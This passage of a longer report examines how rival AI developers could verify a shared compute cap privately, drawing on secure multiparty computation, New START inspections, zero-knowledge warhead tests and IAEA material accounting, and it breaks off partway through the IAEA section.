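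Massachusetts has since adopted the method for the whole state. A law signed in 2024 requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit wage data, and Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* describes the system that will add it up. In Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*, the project's leader put participation in the first statewide run, which produced a report on the make-up of the workforce, at 30 to 40%. He considered this strong for a first attempt, but coverage was still far from complete despite the legal duty and good privacy.

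### What went wrong in practice

Getting from the idea to the first collection took two years. The computation is simple, so most of that time went into explaining the method to employers and making it easy to use. The researchers chose a protocol that executives and lawyers could follow. Some participants still insisted that the council and the university sign non-disclosure agreements, even though their data would look like random noise to either institution. Lapets and colleagues think a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have been more useful.

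Most of the practical problems involved web browsers, operating systems and users. On the day of the first collection, one user offered to fax the spreadsheet to the council if the website didn't work, which would have revealed the figures the system was meant to keep private.

Mistakes are also harder to fix when nobody can see the entries. In the 2016 data, the average employer had a payroll of about $160 million. If one such employer had typed its figures in cents instead of dollars, it would have added almost $16 billion to a true total of $11 billion, and no one could have looked through the entries to find the error. The web page therefore warned users about implausible numbers, and employers could resubmit until the session closed.

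A sister project had a different problem in 2018, when nine companies were pooling figures on their dealings with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted no number above 2³² − 1 (about 4.29 billion), and one company's figure was larger. The team rebuilt everyone's data for a wider range during the session without reading it, but in doing so learned which company had exceeded the limit. This did no harm, because anyone could infer it from the company's published earnings. If developers were pooling figures on their compute, a similar accident might reveal which of them had the most.

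### Adding 40, 35 and 20

The Boston system splits each figure into two pieces, a masked total and a mask, and relies on two organisations to keep them apart. Rival developers may not have two such organisations, but they can do the same thing among themselves with a method called secret sharing.

Suppose that A has used 40 units of compute, B 35 and C 20, under a shared cap of 100. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 1,000, so 1,040 becomes 40. Then:

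1. A picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, here 310 and 520, and calculates a third, 210, so that the three add up to 40 modulo 1,000. These are A's shares. B and C split their own figures in the same way.
2. Each party keeps one of its shares and privately sends one to each of the others.
3. Each party adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the total.
4. Anyone can add the three announced totals to get the sum.

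| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 40 | 310 | 520 | 210 | 40 |
| Shares of B's 35 | 700 | 150 | 185 | 35 |
| Shares of C's 20 | 400 | 90 | 530 | 20 |
| Announced total | 410 | 760 | 925 | 95 |

The announced totals add up to 2,095, which is 95 modulo 1,000. The group is under its cap.

This method keeps B's and C's figures private from A. A holds one share from B, 700, and one from C, 400, and has heard the totals 760 and 925. It can deduce that B and C used 55 units between them, because the sum is 95 and its own figure is 40, but it can't tell how they divided the 55. If B had used 5 units and C 50, B's last share could have been 155 instead of 185 and C's last share 560 instead of 530, and A would have seen the same numbers. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the numbers A has don't contain that information.

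The shares are more vulnerable in transit. The Boston study encrypted its masks with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which cryptographers already considered too short for long-term secrets. A rival state could record such messages and decrypt them years later. But each party sends only two short numbers, so couriers could carry them instead.

The modulus has to be larger than any possible sum. If the three had used 1,095 units, the calculation would also have given 95. In practice the parties would choose a modulus with dozens of digits, which adds almost no computation.

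*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) applies nearly the same arithmetic to banks, so that regulators and the public could see risks building up across the financial system without any bank revealing its positions. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Every bank adds the numbers it has received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it has sent, and publishes the result. Each random number is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel in the sum. The paper demonstrates the method on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. Those figures were already public, so the demonstration did not test whether banks would take part.

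### What the answer gives away

The method hides everything except the result, but the result may reveal a lot. If there are only two parties, each can work out the other's figure from an exact sum. With three, a party that has outside information can learn nearly as much. A knows that B and C used 55 units together, so if an estimate puts B between 33 and 38, C must be between 17 and 22. Outsiders already publish estimates of developers' fleets, and combining these with a sum that seems harmless may reveal roughly what one developer used.

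Breaking the sum into subtotals can reveal more about individual developers. If only one developer uses a type of chip, the subtotal for that chip is that developer's figure. The Boston software released results only with at least five contributors, but that rule doesn't protect the remaining figure in a category where four of five contributors enter zero.

Kaptchuk, Benoit-Bryan and colleagues met the problem in a similar study of art museum staff, described in *The Good, The Bad, and The Ugly*. They conclude that multiparty computation provides no way to discuss how much a result discloses. Their partner, an organisation of museum professionals, wanted to publish the raw data as an appendix, as social scientists often do. Developers would have to decide what they are willing to reveal before choosing a protocol, because the protocol will compute whatever they ask for, however much the result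 discloses.

Revealing only whether the total is under the cap gives away less than revealing the total itself. If the United States used 60 and the total is under the cap, it learns only that China used no more than 40. But comparing two hidden numbers takes a more complicated computation than adding them. The museum study involved many comparisons and took 15 to 30 hours per run over ordinary internet connections, with frequent crashes. A single comparison is a far smaller job and shouldn't be an obstacle.

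But repeated answers narrow the range. Suppose China stays at 35 while the United States grows from 50 to 55, 60 and 65 over four quarters. From four yeses, the United States learns that China is at or below 50, then 45, 40 and 35. A party that lies about its own figure can narrow the range much faster. If the parties could rerun the check for the same quarter, the United States could enter 65, get a yes, enter 66, get a no, and conclude that China's figure is exactly 35. Seven well-chosen entries are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 100. The parties should therefore seal their figures before the check and allow one answer per period.

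Exact sums have a similar weakness when the group's membership changes. If D joins and the total rises from 95 to 112 while the others' use stays the same, D has used 17. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) call this an intersection attack in their paper on Prio, a system for collecting statistics from large numbers of phones, cars or web browsers without seeing any one user's data. Each device splits its data into shares and sends them to a handful of servers, whose operators learn only the total as long as at least one server is honest.

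Parties can also collude. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract 40 and 35 from the total of 95 and learn that C used 20. No protocol can prevent this, because they need only their own figures and the total. Collusion is harder with more parties. In a group of six, five would have to collude to learn the sixth's figure, although any four could learn the sum of the other two. But there are only about five or six leading American developers, and if some of them share investors or suppliers, collusion is plausible.

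The Boston design has a different weakness, which is that the university and the council could work together to expose every employer's figures. They had good reasons not to, since both wanted the study to succeed and would have risked lawsuits. The design also assumes that all parties are what cryptographers call "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn something extra from the messages. Competing AI developers may not follow the protocol.

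### False figures

C can lower the sum to 80 by entering 5 instead of 20. It can lower the sum further, to 35, by entering 960, which is equivalent to −40 modulo 1,000 and so cancels 40 units of the others' compute.

Abbe and colleagues accept that their method can't guarantee truthful inputs, and would rely on random examinations and severe penalties, as regulators already do. They also argue that privacy makes people more honest, because a bank whose figure stays secret has no reason to disguise it, while lying could damage its reputation. That is plausible for a statistic, and probably for Boston's wage data, since no employer gains from slightly changing the city average. The argument doesn't carry over to a cap, because a developer that understates its compute can use more, and the privacy that protects its trade secrets also hides the false figure.

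Cryptography can rule out some of these lies. A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between two limits, such as 0 and 100. In one simple version, C writes its figure in binary, seals each digit separately, and proves that every digit is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up its figure. Seven binary digits can only express numbers from 0 to 127, so C cannot enter −40. Prio makes a similar check on data split into shares. Each device sends the servers pieces of a proof along with pieces of its data, and the servers check the proof together without reassembling the data. On five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy, while conventional zero-knowledge proofs were 267 times slower. Either would be fast enough for half a dozen developers reporting once a month.

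A range proof can't detect a participant who submits 5 when the true figure is 20, if both numbers are within the allowed range. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h but can always report a false speed within the range.

C can also enter its figure honestly and cheat at the end. If it hears A announce 410 and B announce 760, it can announce 915 instead of 925, and the sum drops from 95 to 85. Prio doesn't protect against this, because its totals are correct only if every server is honest. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh left out this protection partly because it weakens privacy. With five servers, Prio keeps data private even if four of them conspire. If it also had to produce correct totals when one server was faulty, it could keep data private against only three. They accept the risk of wrong totals because a company can replace a bad server,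 but that isn't an option when each server belongs to a state.

Commitments that add up catch this kind of cheating. A party with figure x picks a large random number r and publishes:

seal = gˣ × hʳ

where g and h are fixed public numbers and everyone calculates modulo a huge prime. The r hides x completely. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of the three seals is:

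g⁴⁰⁺³⁵⁺²⁰ × h to the power of the three random numbers' sum

The product of the seals is a valid seal on 95. The parties add up their random numbers by the same share method and publish that sum with the 95. Anyone can then check both numbers against the product. If C has announced 915 instead of 925, they don't match it. If the parties have also sealed each share, the others can see whose total is wrong.

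These seals keep figures secret even from someone with unlimited computing power. However, a party that could solve a certain hard mathematical problem, as a large quantum computer might, could open its own seal to a different number. This seems better than the reverse for a limit that parties check every quarter, since a future computer could forge new reports but not read old ones.

The seals also tie the number a party enters in the sum to figures it sealed earlier, just as sealed treaty declarations tie a state to what it declared. If C has sealed a figure for every data centre each month, the product of those seals must match what it enters in the annual total. If chips seal and sign their own meter readings, C can't choose its figure without tampering with the meters. Whether the total can be believed then depends on whether the meters are reliable and every chip has one.

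### Hiding the total in noise

Adding random noise to the published total makes it harder to work out one party's figure by subtraction, repeated sums or outside estimates. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh recommend noise as a defense against intersection attacks, and have the servers generate it jointly so that none of them sees the exact total. The Massachusetts system adds a small amount of noise to its data. The formal guarantee, called differential privacy, is that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one party's figure had been different.

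For a shared cap among a few parties, this gets expensive. Suppose the three developers want to hide differences of up to 5 units in any one figure, so that no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one value as under another. The standard recipe then adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 5 units. The chance that the noise lowers the total by more than m is:

½ × e^(−m/5)

which is 5% when m is 11.5. To catch a total of 100 with 95% probability, the alarm has to go off whenever the published figure is above 88.5. But a group that has really used 95 would then set off the alarm 86% of the time. To keep false alarms down to 5%, it would have to stay at 77.

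So the developers would give up 23 of their 100 units to hide differences of 5 units. Hiding an entire 40-unit figure would take eight times as much noise, which would make the cap meaningless. In a pool of 100 parties of about the same size, 23 units would be less than 1% of the total, which is why noise suits wage statistics better than an agreement among three developers. Repeated results also weaken the protection. If usage stays constant, the average of twelve monthly results is about three and a half times as precise as a single one.

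### Quotas remove the need for a sum

Much of this difficulty comes from requiring a total. Suppose instead that A, B and C have fixed quotas of 45, 35 and 20, which add up to 100. Each seals its usage and proves that its quota minus its usage is not negative. If A used 40, anyone can turn its seal on 40 into a seal on 45 − 40, because A's quota is public. A then gives a range proof that this hidden number, 5, lies between 0 and 127. If A had used 50, the hidden number would have been −5. In modular arithmetic, that becomes a number too large to fit in seven binary digits, so the proof would have failed.

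If all three proofs succeed, then:

A + B + C ≤ 45 + 35 + 20 = 100

and nobody has added anything up. A and B can't isolate C's figure, because there is no total to subtract from, and all they learn is that C is at or below 20. The method works just as well for two states. Each party can also submit its proof without waiting for the others, and a party that exceeds its quota can't produce one, so everyone knows who it is.

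Dividing the cap into quotas makes it less flexible. If A uses 30 units, B 40 and C 20, the group's total of 90 is well within the cap, but B has exceeded its quota. If the parties can accept this, and what negotiating the quotas reveals, a shared cap needs no joint computation, and most of the remaining work is checking each party's own figure.

A joint sum matters when the cap has not been divided into quotas, or when parties trade quotas secretly, as they might under a permit system. If A sells B an undisclosed amount, the public no longer knows either quota. Each party can still prove that its usage is below its sealed quota, but someone has to check that the sealed quotas add up to 100. Additive commitments make this check easy. The parties multiply the seals on their quotas and open only the product, which reveals only the total of 100 that everyone already knew.

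### Who cuts after a breach

When a group exceeds a shared cap that isn't divided among its members, cryptography alone can't settle who is at fault, so the agreement has to say in advance who must cut. Suppose C grows from 20 units to 29, which takes the total from 95 to 104. Only C knows where the extra units came from, and it could reasonably say that no rule stopped it from using 29.

The simplest rule is that everyone cuts by the same percentage. To get from 104 to the cap of 100, each party reduces its usage by 3.8% and uses sealed figures to prove it has done so without revealing its usage. A falls from 40 to about 38.5 and B from 35 to 33.7, while C ends up at 27.9. C has kept nearly 8 of the 9 units it added, partly because A and B cut their own usage to make room. The rule therefore gives each party a reason to expand before the others do, which encourages the race it was meant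 to slow.

The parties could instead blame whichever of them grew the most. They would keep their sealed figures from the previous period and jointly compute who had the largest increase, revealing only that party's name. This would identify C without disclosing its 29 units. But it would favour parties that were already large when the agreement started, so a small developer might well refuse to join.

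The parties could also agree on fallback quotas, say 42, 36 and 22, that apply only after a breach. A and B could prove that they were within theirs and C could not, so C would have to cut. This keeps the flexibility of an undivided cap in normal years, but the parties still have to negotiate quotas.

Each of these rules applies only after the compute has been used, when the most the group can do is subtract the excess from next year's cap. It would be better to compute the sum beforehand. At the start of each quarter, every party could seal the most it plans to use, and a joint computation would check that the sealed plans add up to no more than 100. Each party's plan would then be its secret quota for the quarter. At the end of the quarter, each party would prove individually that it stayed within its quota, so the group wouldn't need a second joint sum. If a party couldn't prove this,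 the others would know which one it was. The parties could also divide the total differently each quarter.

This arrangement gives everyone a reason to ask for more than they need, because submitting a plan is free. If A, B and C seal plans of 50, 45 and 30, the total is 125 and someone has to accept less. Cutting every plan by a fifth would bring the total down to 100, but the parties would expect the same cut next time and ask for even more. Charging them for what they reserve would discourage this, if the price were high enough to matter to companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

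## Nuclear arms limits: counting weapons without revealing their design

New START, in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, set the same three fixed limits on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Because the limits applied to each country separately, each could prove its own compliance without anyone adding the two arsenals together. The two governments shared a great deal of information about their missiles, but not how their warheads work.

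### What each side could have

The limits come from a US Department of Defense summary, and the Russian figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

| What the treaty counted | Limit for each side | Russia on 1 March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber | 1,550 | 1,474 |
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 526 |
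| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 761 |

A launcher is a silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires a missile, and it counts as deployed when it is loaded with one. A country with hundreds of empty launchers could load them quickly if the treaty collapsed. The limit of 800 was meant to prevent this, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

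The earlier START treaty assumed a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Bombers had no loaded warheads to count because neither side kept them armed, so the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although it can carry many more. A table that converts different AI chips into a common unit would similarly have to compromise between accuracy and convenience.

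New START also left a lot out, including warheads in storage. Perry and Zhukov (2025) point out in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* that nuclear treaties have concentrated on long-range delivery systems, which has left shorter-range warheads outside formal verification. Silos, submarines and bombers are much easier to find and count than a warhead in a bunker. New START did well on coverage partly because its negotiators set limits on things that are hard to hide.

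### Databases, serial numbers and notices

Every six months, each side gave the other a complete database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other whenever it moved, converted or destroyed a listed weapon. The two sides had sent more than 2,300 notifications by 2012, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

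Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the owner to apply the number with its own technology and never change it. A missile's number went on its first stage and on its canister or container. An inspector who read a number at one base could look it up in the database. If the database placed that missile at another base, and no notification had reported a move, the declaration was false. Inspectors could therefore detect a violation from a single missile, without counting the whole arsenal.

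Each side could make 18 inspections a year to check the database. Ten were at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors checked deployed weapons and the number of warheads on them. The other eight were at places such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and sites that a country said it no longer used. Both sides used all 18 in 2011.

### Counting warheads under covers

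An inspection of a missile in a silo went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors landed at an agreed airport and had four hours to say which base they wanted to see.
2. Within an hour of that announcement, the base had to freeze. No missile could leave, the silo doors had to stay shut, and nobody could add or remove a warhead.
3. At the base, the inspectors chose one missile. The host had declared how many warheads it carried.
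4. They checked with a satellite receiver that they were at the right silo, then watched its upper edge while the crew removed the front section of the missile.
5. The crew took the front section to a closed room that the inspectors had searched for spare warheads. There it put covers on the warheads, out of sight, while inspectors watched the exits or sealed them.
6. Each inspector could look for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five metres away, and count the shapes under the covers.

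The covers hid the warheads' exact shape, but inspectors still had to be able to count them easily. On the same visit, the inspectors could look into one launcher the host had declared empty.

A missile may also carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys. The host could prove this with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons. The annex sets the pass mark from the natural background, which the host measured twice and averaged:

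pass mark = background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, an object passed if its average reading was 140 or less. A harmless object would exceed that limit by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. The detector produced a simple count, which reveals very little about how the object is built.

The two sides also found a way to trust the detector. If the inspectors wanted to bring their own, they first had to give the host one of the same model to examine. The host could also partly dismantle the sets intended for inspections. The sets then stayed in tamper-proof containers at the airport, and the inspectors picked one when they arrived. This made it hard for either side to rig a detector for a particular visit. A neutron counter is much simpler than the equipment that engineers want to install in data centres.

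### What ten inspections can catch

Suppose a country has 100 missiles and has misdeclared five of them. Inspectors choose ten at random. The chance that the first is honest is 95 in 100, the chance that the next is honest too is 94 in 99, and so on, so the chance of missing all five is:

95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98 × … × 86/91 ≈ 0.58

The inspectors therefore have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. To reach 95% in a single year, they would have to open 45 of the 100 missiles. But if the country keeps cheating at the same rate and the inspectors draw a new sample every year, their chance rises to about 80% after three years and 93% after five.

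If a country has 500 missiles and misdeclares 25 of them, ten inspections have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 25. The size of the arsenal makes little difference to that chance if the share of misdeclared missiles stays the same. The amount of cheating matters much more. Two extra warheads on each of five missiles would put a country ten over a limit of 1,550, which would have little military effect. To exceed the limit by 155 warheads, at two extra per missile, it would have to misdeclare 78 missiles. If it had 500 missiles in total, ten inspections would have about an 82% chance of finding at least one of those 78.

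These figures assume that inspectors could choose any missile, but they visited bases, so they could not inspect a submarine on patrol. They could also use satellites and notifications to decide where to look, which should have made their choices better than random. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary at the negotiations, told the Senate that the inspections would deter cheating because each side would know the other had a significant ability to uncover discrepancies (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*).

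### How the checks ended

Both sides met the limits by the deadline in February 2018. In March 2020 they halted inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. The data exchanges and notifications continued for a time, and in February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by the five years it allowed.

On 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It said it would still observe the limits, but by the following month it had stopped sending the required notifications. In June the United States stopped sending most of its own and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but it continued to notify Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

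Satellites could still show silos and submarines, but not the number of warheads inside a missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout the previous year. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit at times, but was confident there had been no large violation. So the United States could rule out the most dangerous cheating even without inspections, though Russia's earlier declarations probably helped.

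The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*),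 but that is far short of a new limit.

New START's checks failed because the COVID-19 pandemic stopped on-site inspections and Russia then withdrew its consent, not because anyone found a way around them. Better instruments would not have prevented the halt in inspections or Russia's withdrawal.

UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could set its own limit on deployed missiles and prove its compliance to the world without a treaty or foreign inspectors. Under this approach, which UNIDIR calls demonstrative verification, the state would seal a declaration of which silos are empty. A public random number generator would then pick some of those silos, and the state would open them for commercial satellites to photograph. The state could end these checks at any time.

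### Testing a warhead without measuring it

Counting covered shapes works when they sit on a missile, because nobody expects a country to mount dummies on the missiles it relies on. A stricter treaty might limit warheads in storage or require their destruction. Inspectors would then need to know that a closed container held a real warhead. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but would also reveal the warhead's design.

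Engineers first tried to solve this with a computer that analyses the secret measurement and shows only a green or a red light. But the owner of the warhead fears that the computer will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged the light.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains its alternative with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She puts the same secret number of marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each bucket. If the buckets end up equal, the bags were equal, and since Bob doesn't know how many marbles the buckets held at the start, he can't work out how many were in the bags. To guard against cheating, Bob has Alice prepare ten pairs of buckets and checks nine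 pairs of his choice before she uses the last. If she has rigged one pair, there is a one in ten chance that Bob leaves it unchecked.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies zero-knowledge proof to neutron measurements. A neutron beam passes through the object, and an array of detectors behind it records how many neutrons get through at each point, much like an X-ray picture. Before the test, the host (the country that owns the warheads) preloads each detector with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would give.

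Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should end at 1,000 counts. If 300 neutrons register behind a dense part of the warhead, the host preloads that detector with 700 counts. If 800 register behind a lighter part, it preloads 200. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform picture that reveals nothing about the design. If someone has replaced the dense part with lighter material that lets 500 neutrons through, that detector reads 1,200. The inspector can easily detect the extra 200 counts because random variation is only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

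A cheating host could prepare a preload that matches a fake. To guard against this, the inspector has a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a deployed missile. The host brings a preloaded set of detectors for each object, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object. If the host presents one fake alongside the reference warhead and makes a preload for each, there is a 50% chance that each object gets the preload made for it and the fake passes. After five rounds, the chance that the host avoids detection is about 3%.

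Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version of a system for checking warheads without revealing their design. In place of a warhead, they used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood. Their seven detectors contained tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, so they had no electronics to hack. A detector with no object in front of it would show about 1,190 bubbles. When the hidden cubes matched the reference pattern, the counts varied around that number as chance predicts, so an inspector would have learned nothing about the arrangement.

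The researchers also tested four fakes. The test clearly detected a mirror-image pattern, an added steel cube and a missing one. Swapping one steel cube for aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would give a result that far from the expected value about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences of that size. They used no nuclear material and tested from one angle with neutrons of one energy.

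*Zero Knowledge Protocol* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), a review of the 2014 proposal, raised more basic problems. The test shows that objects are the same, not that they are warheads. If every object were the same empty container, all would pass, so the test depends on the reference being a real warhead, and inspectors have to keep track of it between visits. An unsuccessful test also leaks secrets. If the neutron source never switches on, the detectors show the preload of 700 and 200, which is a negative of the warhead. A slight misalignment would show up as edges in the picture. Cryptographers can repeat a digital proof thousands of times, but each measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, so a few dozen per object is probably the limit.

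Researchers have kept looking for better ways to verify warheads without revealing their design. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment in which a filter of unknown composition masks the object, so inspectors can measure only the object and filter together. But according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023), nobody has yet fully worked out an optimal protocol.

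### A declaration that opens one site at a time

New START's database gave each side a list of the other's bases. A weaker state may see such a list as a set of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) uses North Korea as an example. The United States wants North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites before receiving concessions, but North Korea fears that a full declaration would make an attack easier. The paper's escrow lets North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the start and reveal it gradually.

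The method uses hashes, the short fingerprints that a network recorder could take of a data centre's traffic. With four sites, it works like this:

1. North Korea writes a record for each site, adds random numbers so that nobody can guess the contents, and computes a hash of each record.
2. It hashes the fingerprints of sites 1 and 2 together, and does the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. It hashes those two results together and publishes the final hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
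4. To reveal site 4, it hands over that record, the hash of site 3, and the joint hash of sites 1 and 2.
5. The United States repeats the calculation. If it arrives at the published hash, site 4 was in the original declaration and nobody has altered it. It learns nothing about the other three sites.

A state can also disclose its records in stages. North Korea might first reveal that a site is a storage depot, and reveal how many warheads it holds only before an inspection.

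The real design has a record for every point on a grid covering the country, including the empty ones. With points about a mile apart, the grid has 151,200 of them, and Philippe, Glaser and Felten expect only 100 to 200 to contain a relevant site. If American intelligence suspects there is a site in a valley, the United States names the coordinates and North Korea has to open that record. The record shows either a declared site, which inspectors can visit later, or a claim that nothing is there, which leads to a special inspection. North Korea can't add a site after being asked about it, so leaving one out at the beginning is risky.

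The escrow can't guarantee that a declaration is true, and North Korea would learn from every question what American spies have noticed. The number of questions would also need a limit, because anyone who could ask about every point would get the whole map. But fewer than one or two points in a thousand contain a site, so a few dozen questions would reveal little unless the United States already knew where to look. Special inspections would be harder to negotiate, as they were in the test-ban talks of 1963.

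Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, explored a similar scheme for total stocks of warheads. Perry and Zhukov go further with a "Warhead Passport", under which states would seal the data on each warhead and use zero-knowledge proofs to show, without intrusive physical inspections, that they comply with a treaty's constraints. The proofs would still provide no information about a warhead without a passport.

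### What carries over to chips

A sealed register of AI chips could work much like the escrow, with serial numbers in place of map coordinates. Each possible serial number would have a record that either gave the chip's owner and location or showed that the state had not declared it. If an inspector found a chip in an unlisted warehouse, the state would have to open that chip's record, and a blank record or a different address would prove the declaration false. Even in a register with 16 million records, opening one takes only 24 extra hashes. The state could publish a new hash every month, each including the previous one, so that it couldn't change earlier declarations.

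Random checks would also work for AI chips. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one misdeclared chip if 5% are misdeclared. Reading a serial number takes minutes, while opening a missile takes a crane crew and most of a day, so chip inspectors could check far larger samples. They would also need a freeze like New START's, so that nobody could move racks between the announcement and the visit. Under the proposed checks on sealed job records, the inspector already chooses after the host has committed itself, which is the feature Marleau and colleagues valued most in the warhead test.

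The warhead test itself is less useful. It might help show that a chip is physically identical to one both sides have examined, but it can't show what the chip has been used to compute.

Confirming that a register is complete is much harder for AI chips than for nuclear launchers. New START allowed each side 800 launchers, and a new silo takes months to dig in view of satellites. AI chips number in the millions, and a lorry can carry hundreds of them. Inspecting a random sample of registered chips would not reveal any that were left off the register.

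Chips also have many uses and can switch between them in seconds. Changing the number of warheads on a missile takes a crew, equipment and time, so the number almost certainly stays the same from one day to the next, and one visit gives some evidence about the weeks before and after it. But a chip that is answering customers' questions during an inspection may have been training a forbidden model an hour earlier. New START limited how many weapons existed at one time, while most compute limits apply to what chips do over a period, so a visit is not enough to check them.

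New START also provided less secrecy than AI developers want. Each country knew how many warheads the other declared, and Russia's total of 1,474 was public, whereas developers want to hide their equivalent totals. The two countries could accept equal limits because their arsenals were similar in size, but developers that use 40, 35 and 20 units are unlikely to agree to equal quotas. If they chose a shared cap of 100 instead, inspections like New START's could confirm each developer's figure, but the inspectors would learn all three.

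## Nuclear material accounting: how measurement error limits a total

New START's inspectors counted whole objects, but plutonium inside a factory is often a solution, powder or scrap. Operators have to weigh, sample and analyse it, and every measurement has a small error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their records. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let it verify that nobody has diverted material from peaceful uses to bombs. In 2024 the IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

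### What the agency may tell others

States accept this partly because the agency must keep their figures confidential. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for most safeguards agreements, forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any other state, organisation or person. Inside the agency, only the governing board and staff who need the details may have them. The agency can publish summaries if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. It must also request only the information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors read the documents on the state's premises. A state can reject an individual inspector, though repeated refusals go to the board.

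The agency therefore solves the problem of the private total without cryptography, because it sees every plant's figures and other states rely on its conclusions. The United States and China have no such auditor for compute. Nuclear safeguards are also a weaker precedent for them than for most countries, because they are two of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises and offer only selected facilities for inspection. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) puts the world's declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes, of which only about 146 tonnes are under international safeguards.

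The model agreement also lets a state withdraw material for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, if it tells the agency the amount and composition. The state doesn't have to reveal anything classified about the use. A compute agreement could treat an army's chips the same way, although the number of chips may be what the army wants to hide.

### The material balance

Operators divide a plant into areas small enough that they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At the end of each period, usually a year, they take stock and calculate:

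material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including waste. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds 360 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for.

Whether a difference between the records and the inventory is alarming depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, so the difference should be zero, and any other result means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. For powders and liquids, a difference is normal. It can even be negative, meaning that the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

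The standard error is the typical size of the difference that measurement alone would produce. If the errors in the four terms are independent, it is:

standard error = √(opening² + receipts² + shipments² + closing²)

where each term on the right is the standard error of that measurement. In its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022) lists what a well-run plant should achieve, as a share of the material it handles. The figure is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. For stores of waste it is 25%.

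### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

The agency uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

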